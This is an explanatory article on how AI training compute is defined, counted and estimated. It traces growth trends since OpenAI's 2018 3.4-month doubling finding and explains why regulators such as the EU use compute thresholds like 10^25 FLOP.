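# Measuring trends in AI training compute as the basis for compute governance

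## What training compute is and why regulators count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest models, this number has more than 25 digits. Since 2018, researchers have estimated training compute for the best-known models and tracked how fast it grows. Their estimates have become the main evidence for the idea that governments can use training compute to decide which models to watch. The European Union wrote this idea into law in its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

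### What the computer does during training

Most leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and fixed rules for combining those numbers with an input. A language model's input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process a token, the computer multiplies the numbers that represent it by the weights in the network's first layer, adds up the products, and repeats this in each later layer using the previous layer's results. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. Engineers call this process a forward pass. It consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, roughly one of each per parameter, so each token takes about two operations per parameter.

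The weights are random when training starts, so the predictions are useless. The computer compares its predicted probabilities with the token that came next and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then works backward through the layers and calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats the process on more text.

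This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. At each layer, the computer calculates how the loss depends on that layer's weights, which it needs to adjust the weights, and how the loss depends on that layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the previous layer. For each token of training text, the forward pass takes two operations per parameter and the backward pass takes four, for a total of six. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, has the full derivation.

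Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations. Each operation is simple arithmetic, and training is expensive only because there are so many of them.

### An amount and a speed

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, which are a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a chip's speed, just as kilometers measure distance and kilometers per hour measure speed.

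*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. The Nvidia A100, an AI chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so running it for a week (604,800 seconds) at that speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or a thousand running for about a year. Real training runs would need more chips or more time, because they achieve only a fraction of the theoretical peak speed, called their utilization.

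The amount of compute used to train a model does not indicate the size of the data center that produced it. Regulators can set thresholds in FLOP for models and in FLOP/s for data centers. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, did both, with reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster.

The notation is confusing. "FLOPs" can mean an amount, "FLOPS" is usually a speed, and dictionaries disagree about which meaning is correct. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs* argues for dropping the form altogether, and a comment there recommends FLOP for the quantity. The petaflop/s-day, the unit of the first well-known analysis of compute trends, looks like a speed but is an amount, just as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy. It equals 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Heim and Koessler prefer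 the word "operations", since developers might one day train with whole-number arithmetic instead of floating-point.

### Training and inference, pre-training and post-training

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and people can use the model. Running a trained model is called inference. It needs only the forward pass, so each token takes two operations per parameter instead of six. The larger difference is in the number of tokens. For the model of 100 billion parameters above, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and the training run took as much computation as 30 billion such answers. A billion people asking thirty questions each would use the same amount. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most of the world's AI compute already went to inference.

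Training has two phases. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a huge and varied body of data, and the model acquires general knowledge through the prediction and correction described above. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this phase lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then makes the model useful. One common technique is supervised fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem in steps before answering, and models trained this way are called reasoning models.

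Reinforcement learning uses compute differently from pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the operations for one such method. For each problem, the model first generates a group of answers, which takes a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, for every token. A second model, kept as a reference, then processes the same tokens in another forward pass, which adds two more. Updating the weights adds the standard six operations of training. The total is about ten operations per parameter for every token the model generates, compared with six for every token it reads in pre-training. Part of this computation is the same as inference, but it counts as training because the weights change at the end.

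What counts as training compute is partly a matter of convention. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a method guide from the research group Epoch AI, defines it as the operations needed to train the final version of a system, which excludes experiments, abandoned runs and everything that happens after release. Sources differ on whether to include post-training. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took only around 1% as much compute, whereas a recital of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning in the total. The choice of what to count matters more now that, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, improvements come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

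### Orders of magnitude and doubling times

Numbers like 10^25 are hard to picture, so it helps to think in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude above a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and the difference between them is nine-tenths of the larger model's training compute.

Charts of training compute almost always use a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step multiplies the value by ten. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues of the paper by Sastry and colleagues, estimates that compute for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. With growth that large, all but the last few systems would lie flat along the bottom of an ordinary axis. A logarithmic axis shows growth by a constant percentage as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate.

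Researchers state that rate either as a doubling time or as a yearly multiple. If compute doubles every T months, it doubles 12/T times in a year, so the yearly growth factor is

g = 2^(12/T)

and, in the other direction, T = 12 / log₂(g). Four doubling times recur in the literature:

| Doubling time T | Doublings a year | Yearly growth g | Growth over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.4× | about 6× |
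| 6 months | 2 | 4× | about 1,000× |
| 5.2 months | 2.3 | 5× | about 3,000× |
| 3.4 months | 3.5 | 11.5× | about 205,000× |

The shortest doubling time, for the years after 2012, and the longest, for the years before, both come from OpenAI's 2018 analysis. The 5.2-month figure is the current one for frontier language models on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, which also gives it as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

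Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in total growth. Doubling every 3.4 months instead of every 5.2 gives a total nearly 70 times larger after five years. Even rounding matters. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe their thirteen years of growth as a doubling roughly every six months, but 26 doublings would give a factor of only 67 million. A factor of 350 million implies a doubling time of 5.5 months. Rounding that to six is reasonable, but it hides a fivefold difference in the total.

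An error in the compute estimate for a single model matters less for measuring the trend than for applying a legal limit. On a logarithmic chart with gridlines at powers of ten, a factor of two is less than a third of the distance between gridlines. If compute doubles every 5.2 months, an error of that size shifts the model by 5.2 months along the trend, which is tolerable when estimating the slope. But for a model near a legal limit, the same error can decide whether the law applies.

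### Why a regulator would count an input

Compute governance means using computing power to influence the development of AI. A government can subsidize chips for some users and deny them to others, or require developers and cloud companies to report large training runs. Sastry and colleagues group the possibilities under visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (influencing who gets to build it) and enforcement (making sure builders follow the rules). Some forms of compute governance predate any concern about dangerous models. The term covers publicly funded computing centers, export controls on chips, and compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply.

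Governments worry about what a model can do, for instance whether it can help someone break into computer networks, and a rule about capabilities would address that directly. But training compute can be estimated earlier than capabilities can be tested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses the term "determination time" for the moment at which a quantity first becomes measurable. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and will normally do so anyway to budget for it. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and the effects on society appear only after release. That is too late for some duties. For example, if a government wants a developer to protect a model's weights from theft during training, the developer has to know beforehand that the duty applies.

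A model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". A count of operations has its own problems, but it is one number, and it does not go out of date when a new test replaces an old one. In a 2018 analysis, OpenAI called compute "unusually quantifiable" compared with the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithmic innovation.

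Other fields also use crude numerical cut-offs. Bommasani and colleagues cite American banking law, under which banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Size is an easy way to pick out the banks whose failure would matter most and leave small ones alone, although it does not measure how recklessly a bank lends. A compute threshold has the same appeal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and that they do so once or twice a year.

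Whether the comparison holds depends on a chain of four claims:

1. Someone can measure how much compute went into a model.
2. The amount grows at a known rate, so that a regulator can foresee roughly how many models will cross a given line, and when.
3. The amount predicts what the model can do.
4. Training compute can therefore anchor legal rules.

The case for regulating compute depends on several claims, and each needs its own evidence. A perfect chart of compute growth would be of little use to a regulator if capability did not grow with compute. If compute predicted capability very well but developers kept their figures secret, a regulator would have a good rule but nothing to check it against.

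The case for counting training compute depends most on its link to capability, which is indirect. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they regard compute as a "very crude proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter. They think it can justify light duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model, but that decisions about more burdensome safeguards should mostly wait for the test results.

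## The 2018 finding that training compute doubled every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, gave the first well-known estimate of how fast training compute grows. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. Their figure holds up fairly well for the years they covered, but it failed almost at once as a forecast. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the 2018 rate overestimated training compute by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

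### Fifteen results from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 AI systems, choosing ones that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate. The series runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition network that beat hand-engineered rivals by a wide margin in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two programs from late 2017 that the AI company DeepMind trained to play board games by having them play against themselves. The systems in between are other image classifiers, a speech recognizer, Google's translation system and a bot for the video game Dota 2. They counted the operations directly when a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise estimated compute from the number of chips and the training time. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

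AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, using about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Multiplying this by 300,000 gives about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, for AlphaGo Zero. The rise was somewhat more than 300,000-fold, so 2 × 10^23 FLOP is a reasonable round figure.

Because the second criterion was heavy use of compute, the trend describes the largest training runs rather than AI research in general. Amodei and Hernandez acknowledged this and listed some important results that had needed very little compute. One was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Training it in 2017 took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero took that year, so anyone tracking only the largest runs would have missed it.

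They tracked the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data center, because they thought it the number "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". A faster chip does not produce a better model unless someone uses it to train one. A huge data center may be running thousands of unrelated jobs, and in 2018 there were limits on how many chips could usefully work on the same model. As long as researchers kept finding ways around those limits, compute per model could grow much faster than the world's stock of chips.

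The 3.4-month doubling time is consistent with the 300,000-fold rise. A rise of that size is about 18.2 doublings, which take 62 months at 3.4 months each. AlexNet's win in September 2012 and the AlphaGo Zero paper in October 2017 were 61 months apart. The 3.4-month figure comes from the slope of a line through all 15 results, so it did not have to match the two endpoints this closely.

OpenAI later corrected the post. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), a page from an AI forecasting research group, preserves the original wording from the day after publication. The first version gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with Moore's law, the rule of thumb for how quickly chips improve, which it put at a doubling every 18 months, enough for only a 12-fold increase in compute. The corrected version gives a doubling time of 3.4 months and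 a two-year Moore's law, which would have produced a sevenfold increase. The measurement did not change, since the caption of the original chart already gave 3.43 months. Early coverage, such as Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018), repeated the first figures, which is why both versions are still cited.

### Four periods of growth

OpenAI divided the history into four periods according to the hardware that researchers had and how many chips they could use at once. (A teraflop/s, or TFLOP/s, is 10^12 operations a second.)

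| Period | Typical hardware | Compute per result (petaflop/s-days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2012 | Graphics processors (GPUs) uncommon in machine learning | Too little to reach the later results |
| 2012 to 2014 | 1 to 8 GPUs, rated at 1 to 2 TFLOP/s each | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10 to 100 GPUs, rated at 5 to 10 TFLOP/s each | 0.1 to 10 |
| 2016 to 2017 | Larger clusters, specialized chips such as Google's TPUs, faster connections between chips | Up to about 1,700 |

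In the third period, developers usually spread training across many chips with data parallelism. Each chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the training examples, and the chips then pool their adjustments to the weights. Adding chips this way brings diminishing returns, because after a certain point a larger batch of examples barely improves the adjustment.

The methods of the fourth period got around this limit. In architecture search, a program looks for a good design by training many candidate networks, each of which can run on its own chips. Google's Neural Architecture Search trained 12,800 networks this way and used 22 to 31 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero used expert iteration, in which the program looks ahead to find better moves than its network would choose unaided, then trains the network on those moves. The program can play thousands of games in parallel.

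Amodei and Hernandez credited most of the growth to this use of more chips in parallel and to people's willingness to pay for them, and less of it to better chips. In Clearer Thinking's interview *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), Hernandez attributed about a 40,000-fold increase to higher spending and an 8-fold increase to cheaper computation.

### How the last few results set the slope

The 300,000-fold rise was very uneven. Deep Speech 2, a speech recognizer from December 2015, used 0.25 to 0.30 petaflop/s-days, about 50 times as much as AlexNet 39 months earlier. That is one doubling every seven months. AlphaGo Zero, released 22 months after Deep Speech 2, used almost 6,000 times as much compute, or one doubling in less than two months. The 3.4-month doubling time averages a period of fairly slow growth and a sudden jump, so it doesn't describe the growth rate in either period.

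A low point early in the series also made the fitted line steeper. DQN, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, came out after AlexNet but used about 1/200 as much compute. Synced reported that the journalist Dave Gershgorn remarked on this the day after the post appeared.

The results at the top of the chart were the least typical, and some were hard to estimate. The published training details for Google's translation system covered a smaller model than the one in the product. The product's model had 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the smaller model's compute by 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. This was a sensible guess, but this step alone could make one of the largest values in the series wrong by a factor of three.

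Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, both from 2017, used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. No other developer trained at a similar scale until 2020. Most of the two programs' compute went into simulating games to produce training data, according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which concludes that they "single-handedly warp" the trend at the frontier. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterward.

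Such outliers shorten the estimated doubling time. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) refitted the trend using 31 models from the same period, about twice as many as OpenAI had, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, compared with OpenAI's 3.4. When they removed seven unusually large models, including the AlphaGo family, the doubling time rose to 4.5 months. For those seven alone, it was 3.0 months.

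A larger sample gives nearly the same doubling time, and growth was fast even without the largest models, so the 2018 result did not depend on which 15 systems Amodei and Hernandez chose. But the rate was much less certain than a figure with a decimal place suggests. The 95% confidence interval around the 3.7 months runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, or from almost 20-fold to about 4-fold growth a year. Sevilla and colleagues also caution against fitting trends to record-setting models, because outliers tend to dominate such trends.

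### What the authors claimed for the trend

Amodei and Hernandez concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the 3.4-month doubling trend would not continue in the short term. They did not predict that it would continue, and wrote that past trends "are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue". They expected that cost would eventually limit how many chips developers could use, and that physics would limit how efficient chips could become.

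OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years". It estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs had cost a few million dollars to buy, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Companies also ran far more chips for inference than for training and could switch some of them to training. OpenAI therefore concluded that "absolute limits remain far away".

That was too optimistic. If compute grows 11.5-fold a year and chips double in value for money every two years, spending has to grow about 8-fold a year. At that rate, a single project's spending would rise about 200,000-fold, from five million dollars to the world's hardware budget of a trillion dollars, in about six years. Two months after the post, Carey (2018) was already arguing in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that developers would soon be unable to afford such growth.

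Other early critics doubted that the trend had much to do with progress. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, thought the post had cause and effect backward. In his view, researchers use whatever machines they can get, so the chart showed only that they had more resources than before. Hernandez conceded part of this in an interview with Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. He said the work had not made clear whether compute mattered more than data or algorithms, only that compute was worth attention and very measurable. That is a fair description, since the chart's 15 points measured inputs and contained no information about what the systems could do.

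In November 2019, their OpenAI colleagues Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the data back to 1959 in an addendum. They added about ten older systems, starting with the perceptron, an early single-layer neural network. From 1959 to 2012, compute had doubled roughly every two years, in line with Moore's law. It grew by a factor of about 100 million over those 53 years, compared with 300,000 in the five years after AlexNet.

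These older figures are rougher. Many of the papers leave out details of the machines, so OpenAI tried only to get the order of magnitude right. Errors of that size have little effect on a trend that spans more than hundred-million-fold growth. OpenAI also noted that the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, hardly show up in the data. This is not very surprising, because the addendum covers only systems that learn from data. It excludes expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which attracted much of the investment that was later withdrawn.

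The combined chart has an obvious bend at 2012. Hernandez attributed it to AlexNet, which convinced people that larger neural networks were worth training when plenty of suitable chips were already in use for other purposes, such as gaming. Training enough new researchers would have taken years, but anyone could buy more graphics cards right away. The exact date is less certain, because Sevilla and colleagues saw no sudden break in their larger dataset and thought 2010 fit the evidence slightly better.

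### Extending the line to GPT-4

Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs slowed just as OpenAI's post came out. In a forum post, *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. The largest new model was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Lyzhov estimated that a model on the trend line would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. In a policy brief also titled *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser similarly put one of the largest models of 2020 at 600,000 times AlexNet's compute, only one doubling more than AlphaGo Zero used in 2017.

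Extending the trend to GPT-4 gives a longer test of whether this was just a pause after an exceptional project. The 65 months from October 2017 to March 2023 allow about 19 doublings at 3.4 months each, which would multiply compute by about 570,000. AlphaGo Zero used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the largest model of March 2023 should have used about 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than 1/5,000 of that.

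Epoch AI marks its estimate as low-precision because it inferred the figure from the training hardware and the length of the run. Even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten, the gap would still be more than 500-fold. The predicted model can also be checked against its cost. Rahman and colleagues estimated that 10^23 FLOP cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars at late-2023 cloud prices. At that rate, the predicted model's 10^29 FLOP would have cost at least hundreds of billions.

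AlphaGo Zero used so much more compute than the other systems that starting from it is a slightly unfair test of the trend. The table therefore also shows the prediction from a starting point ten times lower, and repeats the calculations with the doubling times that Sevilla and colleagues found for the same years.

| Doubling time | Predicted for March 2023, from 2 × 10^23 FLOP | From 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
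| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 months (OpenAI) | 1.1 × 10^29 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| 3.7 months (31 models) | 3.9 × 10^28 | 3.9 × 10^27 |
| 4.5 months (without the seven largest) | 4.5 × 10^27 | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| 6.2 months (slow end of the 95% interval) | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^25 |

Only the last entry comes close to Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10^25. A forecaster in 2018 could have reached that prediction only by discounting the most striking result and assuming the slowest growth the data allowed. The central estimates all miss. The choice of growth rate matters more than the tenfold change in starting point, because lengthening the doubling time from 3.4 to 4.5 months lowers the prediction 25-fold.

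The gap has kept widening since. For February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, the original trend line gives about 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 27,000 times less.

If regulators get the growth rate wrong, they will misjudge when models will reach a given level of compute. A regulator who relied on the 2018 rate would have expected the first model above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold the EU later wrote into law, between spring 2019 and spring 2020. The earliest model on Epoch AI's list of models above that threshold is GPT-4, which was released about three years after spring 2020.

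## How the training compute of one model is estimated

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute, so the figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP used to measure the 2018 trend line's error is an estimate. Researchers can estimate training compute by calculating the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, by multiplying the speed of the chips by the time they ran, or by working backward from the model's test scores. The first two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either. Test scores give much rougher estimates, and researchers use them mainly when a developer has disclosed almost nothing.

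### Counting the operations

Epoch AI's method guide gives a general formula for counting:

training compute = operations in one forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

An example is one item of training data, such as an image or a token, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The factor of 3 is the sum of 1 for the forward pass and 2 for the backward pass, which takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. This ratio comes from the linear layers, which multiply inputs by weights. These layers account for over 90% of the operations in a model with 30 billion parameters, according to *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025), a paper about training language models with 4-bit numbers.

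In a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the forward pass takes two operations per parameter. Multiplying this 2 by the 3 gives the shortcut set out by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. D includes a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

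For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. Meta disclosed the same two numbers for its largest Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and read 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

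which is also the figure Meta reports.

The formula leaves out part of the cost of attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the ones before it. These comparisons use no extra parameters, but they take more arithmetic as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues put the forward pass at about

2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

operations per token, where the context length is the number of tokens the model processes together and the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. They ignored the second term because it is small when the width is well above a twelfth of the context length. (The European Commission's version of this condition uses the number of parameters in place of the width, a slip that lets practically any language model pass.)

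Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Meta trained it mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, for which the second term adds 4%. For texts of 131,000 tokens, it adds 67%, but these made up only about 5% of the training, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. On average, the second term therefore adds about 7%, which raises the total to about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues' more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. They recommend the simple formula for most purposes, but suggest a fuller count if developers start training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

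The estimate also depends on which parameters are included in N. For the original Transformer of 2017, Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 3.1 × 10^8 per token for the forward pass. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, so the total is about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Putting all 213 million parameters into the 6ND formula gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 37% too high. About 61 million of those parameters are in embedding tables, where the computer looks up the numbers for each token and does no multiplication. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18.

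This problem mostly affects small models. The input and output vocabulary tables hold between 15% and 67% of all parameters in the small models of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), while one such table holds about 0.5% in Llama 3.1 405B. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared a detailed count with 6ND for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the detailed count was between 1% lower and 10% higher. Published figures for the same model still differ a little. Those for Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, include 5.46, 5.76 and 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

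A mixture-of-experts model needs a larger correction because it sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The right value for N is the number of active parameters, the ones a token passes through. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule in its compute estimates for open models. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 3.6 × 10^25, which is 15 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. Mixture-of-experts models can therefore have less training compute than their size suggests. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts two well-known ones, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at about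 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Counting two operations per parameter tends to underestimate the compute of image models. A convolutional network applies the same few weights at every position in an image, so it does far more than two operations per parameter. Epoch AI therefore recommends counting two operations per connection, which also works for networks where counting parameters gives too high an estimate.

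### Timing the chips

If a developer has not described the model in enough detail, an estimator can start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilization

AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, is a good test because its published details allow both methods. OpenAI's 2018 analysis worked it out both ways:

- **Counting.** One image takes 0.75 billion multiply-adds in the forward pass. Multiplying by 2 for the two operations in a multiply-add, by 3 for the backward pass, by 1.2 million images and by 90 epochs gives about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI reports 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, although these rounded inputs give 0.0056.
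- **Chip time.** Two graphics cards with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s ran for about 5.5 days. At an assumed utilization of 33%, they performed 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI published both calculations for several other systems too. All figures are in petaflop/s-days.

| System | Counting | Chip time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
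| VGG (image classification) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

The agreement depends partly on the assumed utilization. OpenAI assumed 50% for Deep Speech 2 instead of its usual 33%. With 33%, the chip-time estimate would have been about 0.16, roughly half the count. OpenAI warned that the method can easily be off by a factor of two. In a comparison of several models, Epoch AI found that the two methods never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

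Utilization is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. Epoch AI's examples include 25% for GPT-3, 56.5% for Google's LaMDA and up to 75% for convolutional networks on a single chip. It also cites a guess of 10% for teams that make little effort to optimize. Its current documentation gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs, so assuming 40% for such a run will usually be wrong by no more than a third.

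Guessing the wrong number format can cause a larger error. Chips work faster with less precise numbers. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one, so confusing the two doubles or halves the estimate. If the developer does not name the format, Epoch AI guesses it from the date and the type of organization. For Image GPT, OpenAI disclosed only that training took about 2,500 days of V100 chip time. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format because a large company had trained the model in 2020. It also assumed 30% utilization and estimated that training took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

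Llama 3.1 405B allows a comparison at a much larger scale. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, got about 400 trillion FLOP/s from each in the main configuration, a utilization of 41%. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the model. Multiplying the chip-hours by the FLOP/s per chip gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 17% more than the 6ND formula. Some of the gap is arithmetic for attention, which the formula leaves out. Much of the rest is probably lost time, because idle chips still add to the chip-hours. Meta recorded hundreds of interruptions from faulty chips, software bugs and network problems.

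Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it has enough information, because utilization is hard to guess from outside. But using chip time has an advantage for unusual training methods. AlphaGo Zero's training included a huge number of forward passes to search for good moves, which an estimator could easily miss in a count but which are included in chip time. However, Erben and colleagues point out that a total from chip time does not show how the operations were divided among the parts of the training.

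In principle, a developer could instead record the operations directly with a profiler, a program that monitors what a chip does. Epoch AI tried several profilers and found that most gave wrong results when the backward pass was included.

### Working backward from test scores

For many leading models, the developer has published neither the parameter count nor the chip time. Epoch AI estimates some of these from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. This benchmark imputation relies on the tendency of models with more training compute to score higher. Epoch AI describes four steps:

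1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known, and for the model in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the scores of the known models as a function of their compute.
3. Read each curve in reverse to find the compute that would normally produce the unknown model's score.
4. Take the median of the results across all benchmarks.

In its simplest form, a sigmoid gives the score s, between 0 and 1, as

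s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

where m is the logarithm of the compute at which models score 50%, and k sets the steepness of the curve. Solving for the compute gives

log C = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

The reversed curve is least reliable when a model scores near the top of a benchmark. A rise in the score from 50% to 52% barely changes the estimate, while a rise from 95% to 97% moves it more than six times as far on a logarithmic scale. Small differences in how developers run a test can therefore shift the estimate for a strong model considerably. Taking the median over many benchmarks helps, as long as most of them are still hard enough that the model doesn't score near the top.

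Epoch AI limited its reference group to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because newer training methods get more capability from the same compute. To test the method, it withheld some models with known compute, fitted the curves to the rest, and estimated the compute of the withheld models. It then repeated the test with the whole Llama 3 family withheld.

| Left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
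| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6× too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1× too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9× too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5× too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1× too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2× too high |
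| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2× too high |

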